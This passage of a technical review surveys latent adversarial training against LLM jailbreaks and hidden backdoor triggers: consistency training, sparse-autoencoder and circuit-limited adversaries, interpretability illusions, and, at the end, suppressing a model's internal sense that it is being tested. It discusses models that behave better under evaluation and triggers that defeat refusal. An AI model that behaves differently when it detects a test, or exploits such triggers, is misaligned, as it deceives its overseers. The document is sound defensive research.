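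A similar loss on harmless requests keeps ordinary behaviour close to the original. In the notation of latent adversarial training (LAT), δ is the difference between the two activations, and rewriting the request produces it. LAT and ReFAT leave δ in place and train the later layers to respond well despite it, while consistency training changes the model so that the rewritten request no longer produces δ. Both activations come from real text, so nobody has to decide which perturbations are realistic.

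Shah and colleagues used about 100 harmful pairs and 100 harmless requests per model. They compared the method with training on outputs, which teaches the model to give the same answer to the rewritten request as it had given to the plain one. To test the defences, they used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacking model against each defended model, and allowed it 40 attempts per request. The attack columns give the percentage of requests on which at least one attempt succeeded.

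| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, output training | Attack success, activation training | MMLU, no defence | MMLU, activation training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94 | 1 | 1 | 83.1 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 30 | 0 | 80.3 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 36 | 14 | 60.9 | 57.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88 | 57 | 33 | 69.6 | 66.9 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97 | 15 | 0 | 75.9 | 70.1 |

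Activation training matched or beat output training on every model, but it lowered MMLU scores by 2.7 to 7.9 points. ReFAT lowered Llama-3-8B's score by only 0.7 points. The attack figures for activation training and ReFAT aren't comparable, because the models and attacks differ. Shah and colleagues didn't test attacks that use the model's gradients, such as optimised suffixes.

The defence seems to take effect before the model starts reasoning. When Shah and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with text in which the model decides to comply, the activation-trained models still refused at least 98 per cent of the time, while most of the output-trained models complied.

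Shah and colleagues then averaged the difference between the trained and original models' activations at the shared positions to get one direction per layer. Adding these directions to the original Qwen3-8B made it refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting them from the trained version made it comply again. The effect was clear in both Qwen3 models but only partial in the other three. Nobody had chosen a refusal direction for this training, so the result is some independent evidence that a ReFAT adversary targets a direction that really affects refusal. It also suggests that the new defence may depend on a single direction, as the old one did.

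Training on real attacks makes the activations realistic but limits coverage to what those attacks reveal. Consistency training needs rewritten requests that already work as attacks, so it can't prepare a model for a trigger that nobody can write. ReFAT needs no successful attacks and could in principle protect against an unknown prompt that works by reducing activation along the refusal direction. Neither method addresses a model that misbehaves for reasons unrelated to refusal, such as one that inserts a flaw into code after an innocent request.

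## An adversary limited to sparse-autoencoder features or circuits

A sparse autoencoder could give an adversary far more directions than ReFAT's one per layer, and nobody would have to decide beforehand which behaviour to worry about. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) used an autoencoder with 65,536 features for a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B. An adversary could search these for the few that do the most damage when changed.

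As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a training run that uses an adversary limited to sparse-autoencoder features or circuits. Sheshadri and colleagues cite Zeng and colleagues (2024) as training against "latent backdoor features", but those are perturbations found by a search that doesn't use a sparse-autoencoder dictionary. The case for a feature adversary therefore rests on reasoning about how its search would work and on experiments with parts of it.

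### The search in feature space

Write D for the matrix whose columns are the dictionary directions d₁, d₂, …, and z for the list of feature strengths that the encoder computes from an activation h. Including the reconstruction error e,

h = c + Dz + e

The adversary chooses new strengths z′, and the model continues from

h′ = h + D(z′ − z) = c + Dz′ + e

The procedure keeps the error e unchanged. If it passed on only c + Dz′, the model might behave differently even when the adversary had changed nothing.

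One round of training would go as follows:

1. Run the model on a prompt up to the chosen layer, and compute z at each token position the adversary may edit.
2. Set z′ = z and run the remaining layers.
3. Compute g, the gradient of the adversary's objective with respect to h′. For feature k, the objective rises by g·dₖ per unit of strength.
4. Change z′ to raise the objective, then restore the limits: set negative strengths to zero, lower any strength that exceeds its cap, and undo all but the K most useful changes.
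5. Run the later layers again and repeat steps 3 and 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Hold z′ − z constant and update the model's weights towards the good answer, with a further loss on ordinary prompts to protect its abilities.

Only the first five steps differ from norm-ball training. The autoencoder stays frozen throughout, so its dictionary may describe the model less accurately as the weights change.

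### What each limit does

Negative strengths have no meaning in a sparse autoencoder, because the encoder outputs zero when a feature is absent. But banning them would not, by itself, restrict the adversary much. Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream has only 4,096 dimensions, so 65,536 feature directions overlap heavily. If those directions were random, non-negative amounts of them could almost certainly add up to any δ. To move against one feature, the adversary would raise many others that point partly the opposite way.

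The limit on the number of changed features, K, prevents this. With random directions, the ten features that best match a typical δ would capture only about 3.5 per cent of its squared length. The limited adversary then cannot do most of what a norm-ball adversary can.

It is less clear how small K can be. Suresh and colleagues ran 9,938 jailbreak prompts on Llama-3.1-8B and compared the features active at the last token of successful prompts with those of prompts the model refused. Of the 100 features most correlated with success, the average successful prompt activated 10.2 and the average unsuccessful one 5.3. Picking features by their correlation with success makes some gap inevitable, but the successful prompts also activated more features overall. A small GPT-2 model that the researchers had trained only on clean children's stories likewise activated nearly 30 per cent more features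 when every word contained a typing error. An adversary allowed to change only two or three features might therefore be unable to imitate a real jailbreak.

Choosing which K features to change is also harder than following a gradient. An adversary that uses the gradient only for the features it has already selected may never try the others. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) addresses the same problem for adversaries that may change only a few numbers in the input. During training, it switches at random between using the gradient for only the selected numbers and using the unrestricted gradient, and it runs 20 search steps per batch. Norm-ball training uses about as many steps, so limiting K needn't make training much slower.

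The third limit caps each strength at the highest value seen on a reference set of real text. This limit could give a feature adversary its biggest improvement over whitening. Whitening made it almost impossible to switch on the direction that reaches 40 on one token in a million and is otherwise zero. With this cap, the adversary can raise it to 40, provided the autoencoder has a feature for it and the reference text contains at least one such token. A sample of a million tokens has about a 37 per cent chance of containing none, while a sample of ten million almost certainly contains some. But no sample would contain the factors of RSA-2048, so the cap on a feature for their presence would be zero.

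If the cap is the feature's maximum activation, a single outlier token can determine it. A high percentile is more stable, but the developer must compute it over only the tokens on which the feature is active. For a feature active on fewer than 0.1% of tokens, even the 99.9th percentile over all tokens is zero.

A developer could also limit the adversary to combinations of features that occur together in real text. The 65,536 features form about 2.1 billion pairs, and the developer could record which pairs are ever active on the same token. This would rule out an activation that represents both a chess opening and a lullaby. It would also rule out the edit that Jermyn most wanted, which turns on "the factors are here" during an unrelated, harmless prompt. *Latent Adversarial Training* compares such edits to intrusive thoughts, which are out of place by definition and which the model should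 learn not to act on. This limit is probably best left out when the aim is to find hidden triggers.

A price on rare features is a softer alternative. Suresh and colleagues measure how unfamiliar a text is to a model with what they call an energy score:

‖e‖² / s + Σ zₖ log((1 − pₖ) / pₖ)

Here s is the median squared error on the autoencoder's training data, and pₖ is the share of training examples on which feature k is active. A feature that is active half the time adds nothing to the score, and one that is active on one token in a thousand adds 6.9 per unit of strength. They don't use the score to limit an adversary, but subtracting its second term from the adversary's objective would resemble Hubinger's weighting by probability. It would also bring back whitening's problem, because using the rare switch would lower the objective by 13.8 per unit of strength, or about 553 at full strength,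 and the adversary might never use it.

Because features have readable descriptions, a developer can also forbid the adversary from making changes that alter the right answer. Suppose the adversary turns on a feature for weapons while the model reads a question about gardening. Training the model to answer helpfully anyway would teach it to ignore that feature, even though it needs that feature to refuse real weapons requests. Turning the same feature off during a request for a bomb recipe is safer, because the request is still harmful and the model should still refuse.

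### A worked example

Suppose each activation is a vector of two numbers and the gradient of the adversary's objective is g = (0.6, −0.8). The dictionary has three features, A, B and C, and only B is active. In reference text, A's activation never exceeds 0.9.

| Feature | Direction | Gain per unit of strength | Current strength | Best allowed strength | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
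| B | (0, 1) | −0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.24 |
| C | (0.71, 0.71) | −0.14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A norm-ball adversary with a radius of 1 follows the gradient, so δ = (0.6, −0.8) and the gain is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.0. To produce this δ with features, an adversary would have to raise A to 0.6 and lower B from 0.3 to −0.5, but B can't go below zero. Raising feature C doesn't help, because it increases the second coordinate of δ, and B would then have to fall even further.

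The feature adversary raises A to its cap and switches B off, for a total gain of 0.54 + 0.24 = 0.78. Its perturbation, δ = (0.9, −0.3), has length 0.95, so it also lies inside the norm ball. The norm-ball adversary does not choose it because an impossible perturbation scores higher.

An adversary limited to features isn't always weaker than one limited to a norm ball. If A sometimes reached 3 on real text, the gain would be 1.8 + 0.24 = 2.04, from a perturbation about three times as long as the norm ball allows.

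Now suppose K = 1, so the adversary may change only one feature. B has the steeper gradient, but it has only 0.3 to lose, and changing A gains more than twice as much. Step 4 should therefore rank features by the gain available within their limits, which for feature k with cap uₖ is the larger of

(g·dₖ)(uₖ − zₖ) and −(g·dₖ)zₖ

If the objective were exactly linear, adding up the K largest of these would give the best attack without a search. In a real network, g depends on h′, so the adversary has to recompute g as h′ changes.

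The example also shows that a limit on z′ only partly controls h′. The shift (0.9, −0.3) has a component of about 0.43 along C's direction, so running the encoder on h′ might give C a nonzero activation, even though the adversary left C at zero. Experiments would be needed to determine whether models process such states as they do ordinary ones.

### Limiting where the adversary acts

A circuit adversary may perturb only the outputs of the circuit's components, such as its attention heads, and everything downstream then recomputes as usual.

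In Llama-2-7B, each attention head computes 128 numbers at each token position, and a fixed matrix turns them into a 4,096-number addition to the residual stream. An adversary confined to one head can therefore reach at most 128 dimensions of that stream. With a circuit of 20 heads, it can choose 2,560 numbers per token, compared with 16,384 for a norm-ball adversary that perturbs four layers. That is still a lot of freedom, and the circuit doesn't restrict the adversary to values the heads could plausibly output. To do that, a developer would have to add range limits or a dictionary of features for each head.

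A stricter version also restricts which connections carry the perturbation. If head P passes information to head Q in the circuit, then Q reads P's changed output while every other component reads the original. This stops the perturbation from disrupting unrelated computations. It also creates a state that no input could produce, since in normal use all later components read the same output from P.

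The developer needs good evidence that the circuit is the right one. Researchers usually replace the output of each component outside a circuit with its average and check that the behaviour survives, then disable the circuit and check that the behaviour disappears. Both checks depend on the inputs the researchers use, and ordinary inputs may not reveal the components that an attack exploits.

*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) illustrates this for toxic-text classifiers built on the language models BERT and RoBERTa. Using examples on which an attack had fooled a classifier, the researchers switched off one attention head at a time and measured how much accuracy recovered. The result depended on the training data. For classifiers trained on the Jigsaw dataset, the same head mattered most for both normal classification and the attack. Switching it off recovered 70.4 percentage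 points of accuracy in RoBERTa, and switching off four more heads added only 6.2. In BERT, one head recovered 50.5 points and five recovered 84.9. For classifiers trained on ToxiGen, the attack used largely different heads from those that mattered for clean text, and the best single head recovered about 23 or 24 points.

An adversary confined to a circuit found on clean text would have reached the main weakness of the Jigsaw classifiers but missed much of the weakness in the ToxiGen classifiers. Developers could avoid missing it by looking for the circuit on attacked examples, but they would then need successful attacks before they could train, as they do for consistency training.

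*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* uses circuits in latent adversarial training to save computation. Its adversary works on a reduced copy of a classifier that keeps only the most important neurons in the layers between the attention heads. "Circuit" here means this set of influential neurons, and nobody has to work out what they compute. The method scores each neuron's importance from its activation and gradient. The usual score of this type multiplies the two to estimate how much the output would change if the neuron were inactive. A neuron that is already inactive on the available data scores zero, however much damage it would do if it fired. Jermyn's switch would be such a neuron, so pruning by this score could remove what the adversary is supposed to find.

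### The nearest experiments

Suresh and colleagues come closest on the feature side. They trained Llama-3.1-8B so that successful jailbreaks would produce the same features as unsuccessful ones:

1. Average the feature strengths at the last prompt token over the jailbreaks that the model refused.
2. Run a successful jailbreak and compute its feature strengths at the same position.
3. Adjust low-rank adapters in the attention blocks before layer 19 to reduce the squared difference between the two.

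This method resembles Shah and colleagues' consistency training, but it uses feature strengths instead of raw activations and an average instead of a matched request. It has no adversary because the set of jailbreaks is fixed. Training on 8,012 prompts reduced the jailbreak success rate from 46 to 7 per cent on 1,988 other prompts from the same dataset. MMLU accuracy fell by only 0.09 per cent. The model also refused 3.0 per cent of harmless prompts that looked harmful, down from 3.5 per cent.

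They also report that 90.39 per cent of the jailbreaks that had worked on the original model failed on the trained one. Together with the overall figures, this implies that roughly 2 to 3 per cent of the test prompts got past the trained model after the original had refused them. This regression is small, but an attacker who can adapt to the defence would look for those prompts.

The target in this training is itself an unrealistic state. If each of 100 refused prompts activated a different feature at strength 1, their average would have 100 features active at strength 0.01, which is unlike any of them. The training still worked, as ReFAT's did with zeroed activations. The experiment doesn't show whether matching features works better than matching raw activations, because Suresh and colleagues compared the trained model with Llama Prompt Guard 2, a separate classifier that flagged only 48.3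 per cent of the prompts.

The same method helped the model answer questions about badly transcribed speech by pulling the features of each transcript towards the average for clean text. Exact answers rose from 49.5 to 58.3 per cent on the transcripts, but also from 60.0 to 67.9 per cent on the clean passages. Since the two gains are nearly equal, most of the improvement probably came from something other than correcting unfamiliar features.

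Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, also uses interpretable directions in training without an adversary. It is meant to let a model learn from fine-tuning data without picking up an unwanted lesson that the data also contains. Researchers first find candidate directions, for instance with a sparse autoencoder. According to *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), a person or another model then reads the examples that most activate each direction and selects which directions to remove. During fine-tuning, the chosen layers remove these directions by the same operation that Coalson and Hong applied to refusal directions. Coalson and Hong used it to make the model find another way to refuse, whereas Casademunt and colleagues used it to make the unwanted lesson harder to learn. They restored the directions at deployment.

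One of the three tasks used to test concept ablation was emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Concept ablation cut these answers about tenfold without any change to the data, and the model still learned the coding task. This is good evidence that people can identify directions that matter to training. It is weaker evidence about an adversary, because the ablation is one fixed perturbation that was not chosen to do the most harm.

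Preventative steering does the reverse by adding an unwanted direction during fine-tuning. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on 4,681 answers that a model wrote under instructions to be evil. The researchers compute a vector for that trait from contrasting answers and add twice the vector to the output of the 20th of the model's 28 blocks at every training step. According to *Inoculation Adapters*, the vector already supplies the trait, so training puts less pressure on the weights to produce it, and the trait disappears when developers remove the vector. Latent adversarial training also pushes the model towards bad behaviour, but it trains the model on good answers, so the weights have to learn to counteract the push.

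*Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) also uses a latent adversary, but without a feature dictionary. Its inner step learns, without labels, several directions that turn activations into simulated jailbroken states, favouring states that are hard for the current defence to correct. The outer step improves that defence, a separate function that steers jailbroken activations back towards refusal while the model runs and should leave harmless ones alone. The two steps alternate as in latent adversarial training, but the directions come without an interpretation, and the training improves the steering function instead of the model.

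*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) inserts a sparse autoencoder into the residual stream of the running model, so that later layers receive the reconstruction in place of h. The model's weights stay the same, and an attacker may optimise prompts through the autoencoder. This would suit a feature adversary well. Without the error e, every state that a prompt can produce at that layer is a combination of features, so an adversary with loose enough limits could reach all of them. However, the model loses whatever information e contained.

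### Attacks spread over every feature

The most serious theoretical objection to a sparse adversary comes from work on images. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, studied inputs that follow the same picture as a sparse autoencoder. Each input is a sum of a few directions from a dictionary, plus noise, and the correct label depends on which directions are present. They proved that ordinary training of a two-layer network on such data gives most of its useful neurons weights of roughly this form:

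one dictionary direction + a very small amount of all the others

The second part, which they call a dense mixture, accumulates because each training step moves the weights towards whatever correlates with the label, and every dictionary direction correlates slightly with the label. Training on ordinary inputs doesn't remove the mixture because those inputs contain too few directions at once to activate it.

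A numerical example shows why an attacker can exploit it. Suppose the dictionary has 10,000 directions, an input contains 25 of them at strengths of plus or minus 0.2, and a neuron's mixture contains 0.0025 of each. The table compares how much the mixture adds to the neuron's input in three cases, each with a total length of 1.

| What the neuron receives | Directions involved | Change in each | Effect through the mixture |
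|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary input, with random signs | 25 | 0.2 | about 0.0025 |
| The worst perturbation of ten directions | 10 | 0.32 | about 0.008 |
| The worst perturbation of all directions | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

The perturbation spread over the whole dictionary has about 100 times the effect of an ordinary input and 32 times that of the best sparse perturbation. It shifts many neurons at once, so it can change the answer even when it is much smaller than the input. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that an ordinarily trained network fails on almost every input under such an attack, no matter how much data it trains on.

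An adversary with a small K can't make this perturbation, so training against that adversary may leave the mixtures in place. Allen-Zhu and Li note that a network can learn to withstand a weak attack algorithm without removing all of its mixtures. A sparse autoencoder makes the perturbation even harder to produce, because its training penalises small scattered strengths. The encoder would probably set most of the 0.01 changes to zero and leave them in the reconstruction error, which the adversary can't change.

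Their own results suggest, as a partial answer, that adversarial training with an ordinary norm ball removes the mixtures, and that the perturbations that still work afterwards are sparser and look more like real images. They checked this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, by measuring how many learned features it takes to rebuild each perturbation. Perturbations of ordinarily trained networks needed more than those of adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training raised a ResNet-34 network's accuracy under attack from zero to 42.2 per cent, but lowered its ordinary accuracy from 93.9 to 65.5 per cent.

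This suggests using both adversaries. A small norm ball could deal with dense mixtures, which do their damage through short perturbations, while a feature adversary makes long moves along a few directions. The two could work in turn, or the adversary could combine them in a single perturbation:

δ = D(z′ − z) + r, where the length of r is at most a small ε

The objection may also matter less for language models. A chatbot's attacker can only choose tokens, rather than slightly change every pixel of an image, and perhaps no prompt produces the dense perturbation at a middle layer. Yu and colleagues found that a single refusal direction accounted for about a quarter of the shift that successful jailbreaks caused in some models, far more than if the shift were spread evenly over thousands of directions. The rest of the shift could still be dense, and the theorem covers only two-layer networks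 with a dictionary of perpendicular directions, so it is weak evidence about transformers either way.

An experiment could measure how much a sparse adversary would miss. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) reports a similar test on a classifier's inputs. For each input, the method computes a small set of directions from the network's weights, without the usual gradient search. Removing the part of each perturbation along those directions cut the attacks' success rate from 28.01 to 9.20 per cent, while removing an equal number of random directions only cut it to 25.42. Training against the computed directions also took 8.7 times less computation than standard adversarial training with 40 search steps. These directions have no interpretation, but the same test would work with features. Researchers could take norm-ball perturbations that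 make a chat model misbehave, remove the part that ten or a hundred features can express, and count how many still work.

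## Do activations built from features behave like real ones?

A feature adversary improves on a norm ball only if changing feature strengths produces activations like those from real inputs. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption since 2024, mostly to learn how far they can trust sparse autoencoders, and their experiments measure different things.

An edit is nameable if someone can correctly say what it changes, for example that it turns on the feature for French cities. It is typical if the resulting state has the statistics of real activations and later layers respond to it as they would to a real one. It is reachable if some input produces that state. An edit can have one of these properties without the others. An input of four thousand semicolons puts a model in a state that is reachable but not typical. Zeroing the refusal direction is easy to name, but it degraded Llama-3-8B,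 which suggests the resulting states weren't typical.

### Replacing an activation with its reconstruction

The simplest test leaves the features unchanged. It replaces an activation h with the autoencoder's reconstruction, c + Dz, which omits the error e, and compares the effect with that of a random point at the same distance from h. If e were harmless noise, the two effects should be about equal. In early 2024 results for the small language model GPT-2, replacing residual-stream activations with their reconstructions changed the predicted next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as random replacements did. For the outputs of attention heads, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

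Random points may be too easy a comparison, because a random error lies mostly in directions that activations barely use. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) cites later work by Lee and Heimersheim, who used more realistic baselines and found that the errors weren't abnormally large.

According to *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, a linear function of the activation can predict about half of the error vector e and more than 90 per cent of its length. A real input with different features would therefore probably have a different e. An adversary that changes the features z but leaves e unchanged combines the features of one activation with the error of another.

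Discarding e can make a model harder to jailbreak. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that running models from four families on reconstructed activations cut the success rate of jailbreaks by up to a factor of five, with a larger effect for sparser autoencoders. Perhaps the attacks rely partly on information in e, which a feature adversary can't change. Or reconstruction may just make successful prompts harder to find.

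### Activations assembled from features

Giglemiani and colleagues tested how GPT-2 small responds to activations that no prompt had produced. They took the model's activations at an early layer, at the last token of ten-token prompts, and moved each one towards a target in 100 steps. The model's final activations usually changed slowly at first and then sharply. When the target was a real activation from another prompt, the sharpest change came at step 41 on average. When the target was a random point from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, it came at step 52. The step at which the sharpest change occurs is therefore a rough test of whether the later layers respond to a target as they would to a real activation.

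To build targets from features, they encoded an activation, replaced each active feature with a different one of the same strength, and decoded the result. They chose the replacements at random, from features active about as often as the originals, or from equally frequent features that also preserved the cosine similarities to the strongest one. They made 1,000 moves towards each kind of target. For each kind, the table gives the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of sharpest-change positions and the one for real targets. A gap of 0 means that the two distributions are identical, and 1 means that they don't overlap.

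| Target | Gap, steps of fixed length | Gap, steps of 1% of the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of a real activation | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Features matched for frequency and similarity | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Features matched for frequency | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Random features | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Random point with the same mean and covariance | 0.44 | 0.62 |

The last row uses the same information as whitening, so matching the mean and covariance of real activations is not enough to make a state typical. Targets built from features did better, especially in the second column.

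It is less clear how carefully an adversary would have to choose its features. Giglemiani and colleagues conclude from the fixed-length steps that a real activation isn't just a "bag" of features, and that the relationships between the features matter. But their most carefully matched targets were also closer to the starting points, which makes the sharp change come sooner. Steps of 1 per cent remove this advantage. With those steps, random features had a smaller gap than either matched set, although Giglemiani and colleagues write that both matched sets beat random features.

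Synthetic activations did worse in a second experiment. Real activations and their reconstructions are surrounded by plateaus, regions where small changes have little effect on the output. Synthetic activations with features matched for frequency and similarity were about as sensitive to small changes as random points, and those matched only for frequency were even more sensitive. If an adversary moved a model into such a state, a further small change could affect the output much more than it would from a real state. Training would then partly target a weakness that real inputs don't expose.

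This test changes activations more than a feature adversary would. Real activations had about 21 active features on average, and Giglemiani and colleagues replaced all of them. An adversary that changes only a few features would keep most of the original activation. But the strongest feature typically accounted for about half of the total strength, so changing even one feature can be a large edit. The experiments also covered only one layer of one small model. Repeating them with edits to two or three features in a current chat model would show more directly whether a sparse adversary's perturbations are typical.

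### Edits that work through an unused pathway

Grant and colleagues' small network showed that an edit can have the expected effect on the output through a hidden pathway that real inputs never use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. It can arise when researchers patch an activation along one direction v, meaning that they copy its position along v from a run on a different input:

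h′ = h + (v·h_other − v·h) v, where v has length one

This edit seems realistic because its size comes from a real activation. Makelov and colleagues use a network with three hidden units to show what can go wrong. On input x, the units have values (x, 0, x). The output is the third unit plus twice the second, so it equals x. The table shows two ways to make the network treat an input of 1 as if it were 5.

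| State | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Input 5 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along the third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along the sum of the first two | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, the second could affect the output but is always zero, and the third normally carries the signal. Patching along the sum of the first two uses the variation in the first unit to switch on the second. Someone who looked only at the output would conclude that this direction represents the input.

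Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small when it completes a sentence with "Mary" instead of the repeated name "John". They used gradient descent to find a direction that should make the model act as if the two names had appeared in the opposite order. They first searched the hidden neurons of a feed-forward layer (one of the layers between the attention layers) that earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. Patching along the resulting direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent. The layer's output weights map part of this direction to zero, so that part has no effect by itself, yet removing it cut the reduction to 13.5 per cent. Patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. They also found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

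A direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. It reduced the preference for the correct name by 140.7 per cent, so the model tended to favour the wrong one. The reduction was still 127.5 per cent after removing the part of the direction that the relevant attention heads ignore. Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is less prone to the illusion because all earlier updates at that token position pass through it, so no signal can bypass the edit. This suggests that adversaries acting on the residual stream, such as the norm-ball and refusal adversaries, are less prone to it than an adversary that edits the neurons of a circuit.

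Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion" and to the evidence for it. The direction in the feed-forward layer changed the model's prediction in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they regard as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the effect was still significant, because several components normally contribute to the answer and three such shifts together would change it. Wu and colleagues also criticise a further experiment, which made a larger model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Each direction was fitted to one pair of facts and tested on the same pair, so it might not work on others.

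Their main technical point is that the check for illusions can reject a good direction. In the three-unit network, part of the third unit's direction also has no effect on the output. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this remainder without rescaling it gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But the patching formula requires a direction of length one, and rescaling the remainder to that length gives 5 again. The misleading direction also gives 5 after the same steps, so the check can't separate the two in such a small network. It can in GPT-2, where the output weights have many more dimensions.

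Wu and colleagues define reachability formally. They call the set of activations that some input can produce the "data-induced submanifold", which for the three-unit network is the line (x, 0, x). They write that patching operates on this set by construction. The values it copies do come from the set, but neither patched state in the table is on the line. Strict reachability therefore rules out both the good edit and the bad one. The looser test is whether some input produces a state that later layers process in the same way. This test separates the two edits, because a real input of 5 also acts through the third unit and no input acts through the second.

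Even this depends on treating each unit as a separate part of the network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the three coordinates would make the misleading direction look like the genuine one. They think this is less of a problem in real models, where such a rotation would have to mix different components.

### How far to trust a feature's name

An interpretable edit can also mislead because its description is wrong. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) tried to describe a steering vector (a direction added to activations to change a model's behaviour) in terms of features. They computed a vector for willingness to accept correction as a difference of mean activations at layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B, using 340 pairs of prompts, and then passed it through a sparse autoencoder's encoder.

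The encoder gave almost the same result for the steering vector as for a vector of zeros. The most active feature had a strength of 95 for the steering vector and 89 for the zeros. Real activations are strongly negative along this feature's direction regardless of the prompt, and the encoder adds a constant of about 86 to compensate. The steering vector is a difference of means, which subtracts this shared component, so the constant dominates the feature's strength. Making the vector longer doesn't restore the missing component.

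Negative changes cause a second problem. Of the features active on either kind of prompt, 51.2 per cent were more active on the prompts without the desired behaviour, so the steering vector should reduce them. The encoder can't output negative strengths, so it gives these features zero instead. It can also show a false increase in another feature. In one case, a feature that the vector should reduce pointed almost opposite to a second feature (cosine similarity −0.82), and the encoder showed the second feature increasing although it was rarely active on either kind of prompt.

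These results concern how to identify the features in an edit, and they don't show that adding the steering vector produces an unusual activation. An adversary that encodes the original activation and then changes the feature strengths avoids both problems, because it can reduce a feature and never encodes a difference. But a developer who wants to know what a norm-ball adversary has found shouldn't encode δ directly. Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the two activations separately and subtracting their feature strengths, though this gives two chances for reconstruction error instead of one.

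A feature's name may also depend on which autoencoder is used. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) shows that different training runs are likely to produce different dictionaries, and proposes a more stable design. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) addresses feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one's role. For example, a feature for cities might stay off for Paris because the Paris feature already covers it. An adversary that switched off "city" would then leave the model's representation of Paris as a city intact. Replacing random tokens while training the autoencoder reduced absorption and improved results on unfamiliar text.

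Small changes to the input can alter feature readings too. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) adapted the greedy coordinate gradient search to change one token in a short text, and tested it on Gemma-2 models and Llama-3-8B. One version nearly doubled the overlap between the text's active features and those of an unrelated text. Another reduced the overlap with the original text's features to only 20 to 30 per cent. Attacks on individual features succeeded on over 60 per cent of the chosen features, and on about 90 per cent when the aim was to switch them off.

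Linear probes trained to detect a broad property, such as whether a request was harmful, missed it at most 4.5 percentage points more often after the attacks. Li and colleagues conclude that the model's representation changed little and that the autoencoder's reading of it is fragile. The probes support this only for the broad properties they measured, since an added token could have changed much else. But a gentler test also supports their conclusion. Replacing one word with a synonym left an overlap of 66 to 73 per cent, although it didn't switch any of the individually chosen features on or off.

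If one token can switch a feature, the feature's name may be misleading, but real inputs can change the feature's strength. That is fairly encouraging for a feature adversary, though real inputs may not be able to produce its whole edited state, because the token changes other features as well.

### Searching for an input that reproduces the edit

A direct test of reachability would take the adversary's edited state and look for a text that produces it. Li and colleagues' search is close to what this needs. It would have to change as many tokens as necessary, and its target would be the edited activation instead of another text's features. The test could go as follows:

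1. Let the adversary edit the activation at one layer and token position, and record the result h′.
2. Search for a text x′ that minimises the distance between f(x′) and h′.
3. Run the same search on activations from real texts, without giving it those texts, to learn how close it gets when a solution certainly exists.
4. Repeat it for norm-ball perturbations of the same length.
5. Continue the model from f(x′) and from h′, and compare the later activations as well as the outputs.

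The third step is necessary because exact matches will be rare. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, so specifying just the signs of 4,096 arbitrary numbers would take about 240 tokens. If the search gets as close to feature edits as to real activations, but not nearly as close to norm-ball edits, that would be good evidence that features make an adversary more realistic.

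The fifth step is needed because distance can mislead, as the comparison of reconstructions with equally distant random points showed. Matching outputs isn't enough either. In the three-unit network, an input of 5 gives the same output as both patched states, and only the second unit's activity shows that one of them used an abnormal route. The researchers would also have to decide whether to match the other token positions, which still reflect the original text. Ignoring them in the search would make the edit look easier to reach than it is.

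Finding a matching text would show that an edit is reachable, but failing to find one wouldn't show that it is unreachable. Researchers could estimate how often the search misses reachable edits by using models with planted backdoors. They would record the activation that the secret string produces, then test whether the search can find a matching text without being given the string. For a trigger like the factors of RSA-2048, the search would almost certainly fail even though the state is reachable. Developers who removed every edit that failed the test would therefore remove some of the edits that a latent adversary is meant to find.

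## Suppressing a model's internal sense that it is being tested

Relaxed adversaries were meant to show how a model would behave in situations developers couldn't construct. Deployment is often one of them, because a capable model may recognise an artificial scenario as a test and behave better than it would in real use. Developers can try to build more convincing tests, or they can keep an unconvincing test and suppress the activations that seem to represent that it is a test. Suppressing these activations does what the pseudo-input "a request from a real user" was meant to do. Anthropic has run this experiment on several of its Claude models before release. As in ReFAT, the perturbation is interpretable, but the weights stay the same, so the experiment tests the model without training it.

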